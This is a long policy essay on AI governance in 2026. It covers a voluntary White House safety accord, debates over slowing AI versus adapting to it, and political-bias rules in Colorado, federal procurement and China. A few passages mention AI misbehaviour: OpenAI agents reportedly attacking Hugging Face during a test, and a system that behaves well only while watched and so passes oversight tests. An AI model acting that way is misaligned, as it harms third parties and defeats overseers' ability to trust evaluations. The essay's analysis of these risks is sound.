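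Congress may settle the matter. The AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. In November both Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

### The White House Accord

On the morning of September 29, Johnson told CNBC that he hoped any guardrails for AI would be voluntary, as Stan (2026) reported in *'I hope it's voluntary'*. They were. Later that day Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have:

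1. internal controls that monitor its models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of its board to oversee the others.

No law requires the companies to follow the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), but it sets no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The companies don't have to publish the results either. They will meet regularly to agree on standards, and the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry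 Leaders* (2026) says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

An audit could still find a fault that a company had missed, and employees and journalists can hold a company's leaders to a public promise. The promise about hacking also shows that the administration takes some risks seriously. In June 2026 it had gone further by banning two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law because Congress had passed no AI safety law. The ban is hard to reconcile with the view that companies can be left to restrain themselves.

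The accord doesn't address speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models it as a race in which three companies compete for a commercial prize and each considers only its own share of the damage from a catastrophe. Without a common rule, they go at full speed, which, as in his earlier work, means 18 months of development and a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a rule limited them all to the pace that was best for them as a group, development would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 6%.

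If the accord's audits led every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, the risk in the model would fall only to 54%, because the companies would respond to the lower danger by racing harder. If they also followed a common speed rule, the risk would be about 4%.

Gan's model can also be used to test Sacks's advice that a worried company should slow down on its own. If one of the three adopts the slow pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is only 27% of the improvement a common rule would bring. These numbers come from an invented scenario with a much higher risk than most researchers expect. But the improvement is small simply because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals a better chance at the prize.

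Sacks is right that liability encourages some care, but a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a fifth of the loss, and liability couldn't be enforced at all after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

### How Republicans divide

Republicans mostly agree that the United States must stay ahead of China, but they disagree about which policies that requires. Technology investors such as Sacks want companies to move fast with few rules. They think AI will make the country richer and that regulation would protect today's leading companies from new competitors. Many of these investors have money in the industry, which is a reason to check their claims but not to dismiss them. Trump's policies mostly suit them. His first AI order, in January 2025, revoked a Biden directive on oversight, and his December 2025 order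 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

National security conservatives care more about China's access to the technology. *National Review* opposed a slowdown on the grounds that falling behind is a risk "we cannot afford". Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the records of approved chip sales. People who take the race argument literally have good reason to oppose those sales, even when blocking them costs American companies money. Johnson has sided with the investors on regulation and with the security conservatives on chips.

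Populists distrust the technology companies. Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as Axios reported in "OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach" (2026). He also argues that AI threatens working people's jobs and harms children, and that companies should be liable in court for the damage. With Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, he has proposed banning AI companions for minors and requiring the government to test advanced systems before release.

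Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who chairs the group Humans First, wants rules that protect children, workers and national security, "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race", according to ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Those aims are compatible as long as the rules cause little delay, but she would face a harder choice over a law that delayed new models by a year.

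Vance shares some of the populists' concerns. He told his interviewer that the enormous wealth gaps after the Industrial Revolution helped bring fascism and communism to Europe, and he fears that AI could widen inequality again and speed up surveillance. Galbraith (2026) is unconvinced, and in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* calls the vice president's position a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans could copy as they look beyond Trump. Vance sounds more worried than Trump, but he too would let the companies decide when to stop.

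## The case for adapting to AI instead of halting it

Some people who oppose a slowdown do not trust AI companies to restrain themselves. They think dangerous AI will spread whatever governments do to the leading developers, so they would rather protect the places it would harm, such as hospitals, power grids and workplaces.

### AI as a "normal technology"

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades and with people still in charge.

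"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process by which AI changes the economy into three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion spreads the products through the economy as people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a laboratory breakthrough doesn't immediately change hospitals or factories.

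Invention slows when researchers lack suitable chips or crowd around popular ideas, as they did during the decades when they neglected neural networks. Narayanan and Kapoor think limits on invention matter least, because they expect most of AI's benefits and dangers to come from using it rather than developing it.

Innovation is slow where mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person after playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers couldn't safely let them learn by trial and error on real roads. Experienced workers also know much that nobody has written down, so developers have to discover it one industry at a time.

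Diffusion can take even longer. When electricity arrived, factory owners who simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. They needed about 40 years to learn to put power where the work happened, rearrange their buildings around production lines and train workers differently.

In medicine, caution slows the spread of AI even more. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

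### Why they prefer resilience to restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. They expect these policies to weaken over time, because the methods are public and training keeps getting cheaper. A government that relied on them would also have no other protection if someone leaked or stole a model.

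Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build a model that is impossible to misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email may have no information showing whether the user is a marketer or a criminal trying to steal a password. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training help against the criminal whether a person or a model wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, meaning the ability to take a shock and keep working.

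They also think a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they consider estimates of the risk from AI too subjective to justify such restrictions.

They still support some regulation, including transparency rules, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and they want each industry's regulators to control how people use AI in that industry. For example, they say the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because it lost its licence.

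In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the case for calm about jobs but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies could release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* answered him in May 2026. It acknowledges that slow diffusion is a reason for calm about employment but not about misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for diffusion. Its argument about misuse relies instead on defenders gaining as much from AI as attackers do.

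They accept that restrictions can gain some time, but think it would be only a few months. They say AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need. This is only partly right, because scarce chips are a bottleneck for training a frontier model, though not for copying an open-weight one.

### The exchange with the authors of *AI 2027*

The forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in the same month as the Princeton essay. In its scenario, AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. The group replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

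"AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" argued that the boldest users of a technology matter more than the most cautious. Hospitals are slow to approve software, but in one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure hours of use, noting that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Both sides can be right, because a doctor who occasionally asks ChatGPT a question counts as a user but barely changes how a hospital works.

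The group's better argument is that if AI speeds up research at the AI companies themselves, slow adoption in places like hospitals won't hold that research back. These companies face little regulation, employ experts and can use a new model as soon as they have it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a brilliant model would still need years of clinical trials to cure a disease. This is convincing about benefits, which usually need other people's cooperation, but harm is often possible without it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, with no customer involved, which counts against the view that the dangers come mainly from deployment.

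The two sides also disagree about how capable AI can become. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project saw no reason why the limit should be at the human level. In "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues later reported that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. This makes a human-level limit look less likely, but it doesn't refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly.

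In November 2025 the two teams published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They still expected very different futures, but according to an AI-generated abstract of the article, both wanted independent audits, limits on AI's control of critical systems, and a way to prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement. Preventing it would restrict what companies do inside their own laboratories, so Narayanan and Kapoor moved somewhat away from pure adaptation by agreeing to this.

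Narayanan has since qualified his view, saying at a conference in July 2026 that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). He thinks companies may achieve self-improvement in the laboratory, but that it wouldn't automatically produce superintelligence or put everyone out of work.

In an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he also said that AI will do any task people can specify precisely, leaving them the vaguer work of deciding what to do next. That is a large concession for a theory called "AI as Normal Technology". One contributor to a forum discussion, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, thinks "normal" is the wrong word for AI that could replace people in much of what they do, even if that takes decades.

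### Third Way's argument that slowing down is futile

Third Way, a centre-left American think tank, reaches a similar policy from a different starting point. In *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, Mike Sexton calls regulating AI to slow it down "a fool's errand". He argues that the technology will advance anyway and will turn out worse if China leads.

Those two reasons are in tension, because American rules couldn't give China the lead if they had no effect on the speed of AI. Sexton presumably means that the rules would slow American developers without slowing the world much. This repeats the race argument and has the same limits.

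Sexton's plan has three parts: advance, protect and implement. To protect people, he would reverse job cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency and let people contest some decisions made with biased AI, such as decisions about loans. The "implement" part includes retraining workers and trying AI tutors in public schools. The "advance" part would make it easier to build data centres, and if that sped up AI, the country would have less time to carry out the rest of the plan.

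Support for adaptation doesn't follow party lines closely. Sexton wants to persuade Democrats to be less hostile to technology, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry about inequality and want stronger safety nets. Others who oppose a slowdown include the investor Marc Andreessen, who, as Sexton notes, called delaying life-saving AI through regulation "a form of murder". Andreessen objects to the delay itself, while the other three mainly doubt that restrictions would work.

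### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

An academic framework makes it easier to see what adaptation includes. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe harm from AI as a chain of five events. Someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Bans and release limits act on the first two. Adaptation leaves those alone and acts on the other three:

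- Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or more costly, for instance by punishing it.
- Defence makes the dangerous use less likely to succeed.
- Remedy reduces the damage after it has succeeded.

The effects of avoidance, defence and remedies multiply. Suppose avoidance prevents half of all attempted attacks, defence stops half of the rest, and remedies halve the damage from those that succeed. Then only an eighth of the original damage remains. But if AI makes attempted attacks ten times as common, total damage is still 25% higher than before. No remedy would exist for a catastrophe that killed everyone, so protection would depend entirely on avoidance and defence.

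Bernardi and colleagues say society must repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and check whether they work. They point out that this process took decades with smoking. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, they present adaptation as a complement to limits on AI's abilities, much as countries build flood defences while cutting emissions.

### Cyber defence

Cyber attackers and defenders can use the same AI to find flaws in software. Defenders have some advantages, since they can examine their own systems from the inside and repair what they find. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that free tools have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years and have mostly helped defenders.

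But once someone finds a flaw, the software's maker still has to write a repair, and every hospital and power company that uses the software has to install it, sometimes on equipment that is hard to switch off. Avoidance would mean catching intruders early and prosecuting them across borders. Remedies include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid.

Unlike large software companies, schools, hospitals and small public agencies often can't pay for their own defence, so Narayanan and Kapoor want public money for AI-assisted testing of these institutions' systems and for rewards for people who report flaws. OpenAI's grants for cyber defence and Anthropic's Project Glasswing help, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider them insufficient. They give no budget or timetable for the additional support, which makes it hard to judge whether their plan would be ready in time.

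### Biosecurity

An attacker with a chatbot's instructions for making a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request for dangerous sequences, and governments can track sales of risky materials. Experts can try to get past these checks to find the gaps.

Screening DNA orders would probably cost little compared with a pandemic. DNA suppliers would pay first and pass the cost on to laboratories, and a legal requirement would stop suppliers that skip screening from undercutting the others. Many suppliers could start within months.

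Defences and remedies take longer to develop in biology than in computing. COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first Western approvals, which was exceptionally fast, so stopping attackers before they start matters more in biology. Governments would have to pay for most of the preparation against biological attacks, as they do for other pandemic defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor say governments have long spent far too little.

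### What the 2026 data show about jobs

The figures for 2026 mostly support the idea that AI spreads more slowly than it improves. Answers to one Census question show that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, "Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future", and Alex Tabarrok, "AI and Employment", both August 2026). McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

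Software shows why the effect can lag. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code is only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI made that part ten times faster and changed nothing else, a 30-hour task would still take 21 hours. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that, in practice, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026).

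Unreliable agents may be another cause. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically across those releases, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time is useful if it always succeeds at the same tasks, but if it fails unpredictably, somebody has to check everything it does.

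Some people's losses don't show up in averages. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young..." (August 2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI may not be the only cause. Narayanan has evidence that companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. But firms can also cut jobs by not hiring beginners, so evidence about layoffs doesn't settle how much of the gap AI caused.

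Adaptation here means training, help finding work, and income for people who lose their jobs. Workers usually bear the first costs, through lower pay and months without a job. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to compensate those who lose out, and suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. They expect reorganising work around AI to take decades, which would leave time for workers to retrain, since a course might take a year.

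### How much time defenders have

Defenders may have only months to prepare for the misuse of a new AI model. The time available depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the frontier, because attackers can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the frontier and what is publicly available at a few months at most, but they give no measurement. For example, a new model might be able to find serious flaws in hospital software, and defenders might need six months to fix them, with one month to find the flaws, one to write the repairs and four to install them. If the gap were seven months, they would finish in time, but if it were four, the hospitals would be vulnerable for two months.

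A delay by the leading developer doesn't necessarily help. The table assumes that open-weight models are six months behind and that their developers don't depend on the leader's work.

| | Leader has the ability | Open-weight model has it | Time for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody delays | 1 January | 1 July | 6 months |
| Only the leader delays, by 3 months | 1 April | 1 July | 3 months |
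| Everyone delays by 3 months | 1 April | 1 October | 6 months |
| Only the followers slow down, to half speed | 1 January | 1 January, next year | 12 months |

If only the leader delays, defenders see the danger later, but attackers still get the model as early as they would have anyway. If everyone delays equally, defenders have the same six months after the ability appears, plus three extra months for general preparation beforehand. The time between the ability appearing and attackers getting it grows only if the followers are slowed.

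In reality some followers copy the leader, so a delay by the leader would slow them a little. If half of their progress depended on the leader's, a three-month delay would set them back a month and a half. Attackers would get the model in mid-August, but defenders would have only four and a half months after the ability first appeared.

The effect is different if the leader builds the model on schedule but delays its release. Suppose it gives software companies and hospitals access in January and the public access in April. Defenders get three months before any ordinary customer can misuse the model and still have six before the open-weight version arrives. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release. It lets defenders use all the time between the model's completion and the open-weight version's arrival, though it can't extend that time.

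### Objections to relying on adaptation

People adapt to most technologies by making mistakes and surviving them. A society can't learn this way from a disaster that kills everyone, or from one that gives no warning. The attack on Hugging Face was a useful warning because people regained control, but the first failure of a more capable system might be worse. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations test a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones, so they would discover a dangerous one early. A system that behaved well only while people were watching might pass those tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and think AI will also get better at detecting it.

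Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe from misaligned AI "speculative" because more research might show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project compares this view to that of the many people who, in early 2020, waited for proof that COVID-19 would become a pandemic. The comparison is an argument against treating uncertainty as safety, but it doesn't show that restricting AI is the right precaution. Many of the protections that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be useful even if the risk proved real.

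Institutions may also be too slow to keep up with AI progress in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work, which needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. They conclude that governments should become better at ordinary policymaking. That is sensible advice, but following it could easily take longer than seven months. A speed limit would apply to a handful of companies, but a government that can't help hospitals install software fixes might also struggle to run a register of every large computing cluster.

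Another objection is about fairness. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But without a special tax, the costs would fall on taxpayers, hospital patients and workers, most of whom had no say in whether anyone built the technology. A levy on frontier developers would shift much of the bill to the companies that profit. It couldn't compensate people who died in an attack, though, and some people would object to facing that risk however much they were paid. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about freedom protects developers from restrictions based on disputed beliefs, but people exposed to the danger could appeal to a similar principle, and deciding between the two is a question of values.

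### Combining adaptation with a slower pace

Adapting to AI and slowing its development can work together. Suppose defenders need ten months to prepare but have only six. More money might cut the work to eight months, and a limit on the pace of development that also bound the developers behind the leader might give defenders eight months to do it. They would need both measures to finish in time. Problems like youth employment take years to address, so a short delay would help much less than money and training.

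Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days could also serve both purposes if companies shared the new model with defenders in the meantime. Limits that kept it from everyone would be worse, because defenders need strong models too. Vance's complaint that companies couldn't get Anthropic's newest models for defence was reasonable.

The two approaches do conflict over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour these models because they spread power and give more people the means to defend themselves, but admit that openness could make a superintelligence harder to control. A government that wanted to lengthen the window would have to restrict the release of at least the most dangerous models. Narayanan and Kapoor would promote open models cautiously for now and be ready to change course, which requires officials to know what the newest systems can do. Officials could learn this from developers'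 safety reports and outside audits, which defenders could also use to work out what to prepare for.

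## Political aims in the AI rules of Colorado, Washington and Beijing

When they wrote rules for AI, Colorado's legislators worried about discrimination, the Trump administration about progressive ideology, and the Chinese government about threats to its own authority. None of these rules limits the pace of AI development, but political values shaped them more obviously than they shaped the safety laws.

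| | Colorado's 2024 Act | Federal order of July 2025 | China's 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm named | Discrimination in decisions about things like jobs and loans | Political bias in models that federal agencies buy | Content that threatens the state or social order, among other harms |
| Duty | Take reasonable care to prevent it | Supply truthful and neutral models | Uphold "core socialist values" |
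| Who judges | State attorney general | The agency buying the model | Internet regulator, starting before launch |
| Penalty | Fines | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model | Fines or suspension of the service |

### Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined "algorithmic discrimination" as any use of AI that led to unlawful unequal treatment or impact on grounds such as race, sex, age, religion or disability. The Act covered systems that played a substantial part in decisions about education, jobs, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services.

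Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. They had to tell their customers how they had tested for it, and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general within 90 days. A company using such a system had to assess its effects every year and tell people that AI was involved in the decision. If the decision went against someone, the company had to give the main reasons and offer an appeal, with a human reviewer where feasible. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees could avoid some of these duties.

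Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. Violations counted as unfair trade practices, for which Colorado law allows fines of up to $20,000 each. A company that followed the Act's procedures would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless shown otherwise.

The most controversial word in the definition was "impact". Suppose an employer's software has no data on race, but selects 50 of 100 white applicants for interview and only 30 of 100 black applicants. Lawyers call this disparate impact, because the results differ by race even though the same rule applies to everyone. The developer could narrow the gap by removing a penalty for living far from the office, if distance is irrelevant to the job, or by lowering the pass mark for black applicants. The National Center for Public Policy Research (2025), a conservative think tank, warned that penalties for disparate impact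 encourage developers to build in racial preferences like the lower pass mark.

The Act didn't require racial preferences, since it covered only unlawful impacts and required only reasonable care. But "reasonable care" is vague enough that a developer might have adjusted its scores to be safe.

Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's AI Act in court on April 9, 2026. It claimed that the Act violated free speech, burdened trade between states, was too vague and denied people equal protection of the law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case that month on the equal protection claim, accusing Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology".

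The department also objected to what it called an exemption for discrimination that advances diversity. But the exemption covered only systems used solely for testing or for widening a pool of applicants or customers. Encouraging more people to apply for a job is different from choosing among them by race.

A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the Act on April 27 without deciding whether it was constitutional (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The attorney general had also said he wouldn't enforce it while a replacement was pending (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the replacement on May 14.

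The lawsuits can't have been the only reason for the change. Polis had reservations when he signed the original, and legislators had already tried and failed to amend it in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new version came from a bipartisan committee. Robert Rodriguez and Monica Duran sponsored both the 2024 Act and its replacement, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

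The new law mostly requires companies to keep records, tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision, and respect certain consumer rights. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, and the requirement for impact assessments. A rejected applicant may therefore learn that software was involved, but the new law does not require anyone to check in advance whether the software rejects one group more often. Older laws against discrimination still apply.

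### The federal order against "woke AI"

Trump signed his order in July 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), calls DEI one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles:

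1. **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty.
2. **Ideological neutrality.** A model must not manipulate its answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can easily see them.

A vendor can satisfy the second principle partly by disclosing the instructions and evaluations behind a model. If the vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The order doesn't stop anyone from selling a biased model to private customers.

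The budget director, Vought (2025), issued the detailed instructions that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. He repeated the two principles but left out the reference to DEI. Vendors must supply at least a usage policy, a summary of the model and its risks, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests that use pairs of political prompts, such as one request to praise a Republican and another to praise a Democrat. They may also ask whether a developer altered its model to comply with another government's rules, which would include Colorado's.

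Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their purchasing policies. That month the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many agencies, drafted a clause that again named DEI as a dogma. The clause would have let the government assess a system and suspend its use until any problem was fixed, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* reports that a revised version added limits on contractors' liability and was open for comment until August.

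In practice, agencies have relied heavily on what vendors tell them. Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the instructions don't require independent tests and that agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Her organisation and others had complained that xAI's model, Grok, broke the order by promoting conspiracy theories and questioning the Holocaust's death toll. The government kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a military platform available to more than three million people. This looks like favouritism, but Hickok is a party to the complaint, and the lenient terms for existing contracts apply to other vendors too.

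The Cato Institute had objected to the idea before Trump signed the order. In February 2025 Vance promised that the administration would "ensure" that American AI was free from ideological bias. The institute replied that the government could do this only by regulating what models produce or by pressing companies to follow its political line, and that either would itself be intervention. Its researcher Mittelsteadt (2025) proposed opposing bias imposed by governments instead. When the order appeared, he called the use of government purchasing to shape models its "biggest error", partly because he thought foreign customers wouldn't want models shaped by American politics.

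Supporters can answer that the government, like any customer, chooses what to buy, and that taxpayers shouldn't pay for a model whose answers distort history for political reasons. City Journal, a conservative magazine, added that AI may soon shape what billions of people believe. That is a good reason to worry about slanted models, and an equally good reason to worry about a government deciding which slant is acceptable. It is also cheaper for companies to sell everyone the same version of a model, so a purchasing rule can affect people who never deal with a federal agency.

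### China's "core socialist values"

The Chinese rules took effect in August 2023 and cover generative AI services offered to the public in China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, freedom and democracy. They must not generate content that encourages people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. They must also prevent discrimination and make answers more accurate, so on paper the rules include Colorado's aim and part of Washington's.

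A service that could influence public opinion has to undergo a security assessment and register with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A technical standard published in February 2024 set out how to test it:

1. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as subversion, discrimination and breach of copyright.
2. Testers try at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
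3. They try at least 300 questions that the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of them.
4. They try at least 300 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history. It may refuse no more than 5%.

The last step means that a model can't pass by avoiding politics altogether. It has to discuss the political system in acceptable terms.

A company can run these tests itself or hire someone else, but the Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials also question the models directly. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company's model had failed at first for unclear reasons and that the process took months. After launch, the regulator can order corrections or suspend a service, and other laws provide for fines.

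The effects are visible in DeepSeek's R1 model, whose online version restricts discussion of subjects like the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. The Cato Institute cites the model as a warning, because the censorship made foreign customers suspicious of a real technical achievement and some countries banned the service.

### Why a model can't be completely neutral

The American order assumes that developers can make a model neutral. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) summarises research by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, who think this is impossible. People disagree about what neutral means, and a moderate answer isn't neutral either, because moderation is a political position. Someone who wants abortion to be legal until 12 weeks, for example, disagrees with both sides of the American debate. Developers also have to choose what data to use and how a model should respond,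 and each choice can introduce bias.

Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality is still a matter of degree, and they describe eight ways to approximate it. In response to a single question, for example, a model can refuse to answer, present several reasonable views, or warn the user that its answer takes a side. Other approaches apply to the whole system, such as publishing how it works. The last is to have many different models, so that people can compare them or choose one they like. The Cato Institute prefers this approach and relies on competition to provide it.

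These methods have drawbacks. A model that refuses every political question is fairly neutral but useless to a student writing about an election. Presenting several views suits a question about what abortion law should be, but would mislead people about whether the Holocaust happened. The order's two principles can therefore conflict, because when a political movement disputes a well-established fact, a truthful model will seem biased to that movement's supporters.

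The researchers also wrote a set of prompts and recorded which answer-level methods 10 current models used. On these prompts, open-source models showed more political bias overall and were more likely to engage with harmful content. The comparison couldn't show that any model was neutral, because that would require an agreed neutral answer to compare with. It also didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinions.

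An official testing for compliance has the same difficulty. Paired prompts can show that a model praises one party's politicians and refuses to praise the other's, which most people would call unfair, but they don't show how critical a fair answer about either party's politicians should be. R Street Institute's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* argues that neutrality is a worthy aim but doesn't translate into easily enforced policy. A rule against inconsistent treatment would be easier to apply than one against "dogma".

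### Would supporters trust their opponents with the same power?

One way to look for ideological bias in a rule is to describe the power it creates without mentioning its purpose, then imagine the other party's officials holding that power. If the rule's supporters would then object, they probably trust the people in charge more than the rule. The test must change only who holds the power, not the power itself. Someone can support a ban on racial discrimination and oppose a law requiring such discrimination because of their values, without being biased.

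Colorado's 2024 Act does fairly well. It protected people of every race and religion, so a conservative attorney general could have used it against hiring software that put white or Christian applicants at a disadvantage. Most supporters of anti-discrimination law should be able to accept that. They might be less comfortable with the attorney general's power to write rules on what counted as reasonable care, since a hostile attorney general could have made compliance very easy or prohibitively expensive. They would also find the exemption for increasing diversity harder to accept if an official used it to approve efforts to recruit more men.

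The federal order does worse because it names one side's ideas as its example of dogma. Suppose a Democratic president kept the order but replaced "DEI" with "climate denial", and agencies then threatened to drop any model that gave too much space to critics of climate policy. Many Republicans would surely call that censorship. Republican officials in Missouri and Louisiana made a similar complaint in 2022, when they sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts. Democrats who defended that pressure and now condemn Trump's order have a similar inconsistency to explain.

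The Grok complaint is another test of the order, since Musk has been an ally and major donor of Trump's. Officials who cared equally about every kind of bias would have investigated a friendly company's model too. Vought's wording is easier to defend than the original because it names no ideology, but it still lets officials decide what counts as ideology. In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) call for Congress to clarify the limits on agencies' powers so that agencies can't use purchasing to favor particular companies. That proposal easily passes the test because it would restrain both parties.

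Supporters of each American rule say they oppose discrimination, but they define it differently. Colorado's Act treated some unequal results as discrimination, while the Justice Department holds that a duty to prevent unintended ones is unconstitutional. The two sides disagree partly about how often software rejects good candidates, which testing could help to settle. The rest of the disagreement is about whether fairness means applying the same rule to everyone or avoiding rules that hold some groups back, and the reversal test can't decide that.

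### Where the comparison with China fails

The Brennan Center (2025), a liberal legal institute, says Trump's order would make companies conform to the administration's ideology. The order resembles Beijing's rules in its use of vague terms. Both "dogma" in Trump's order and "core socialist values" in Beijing's rules encourage companies to guess what officials want.

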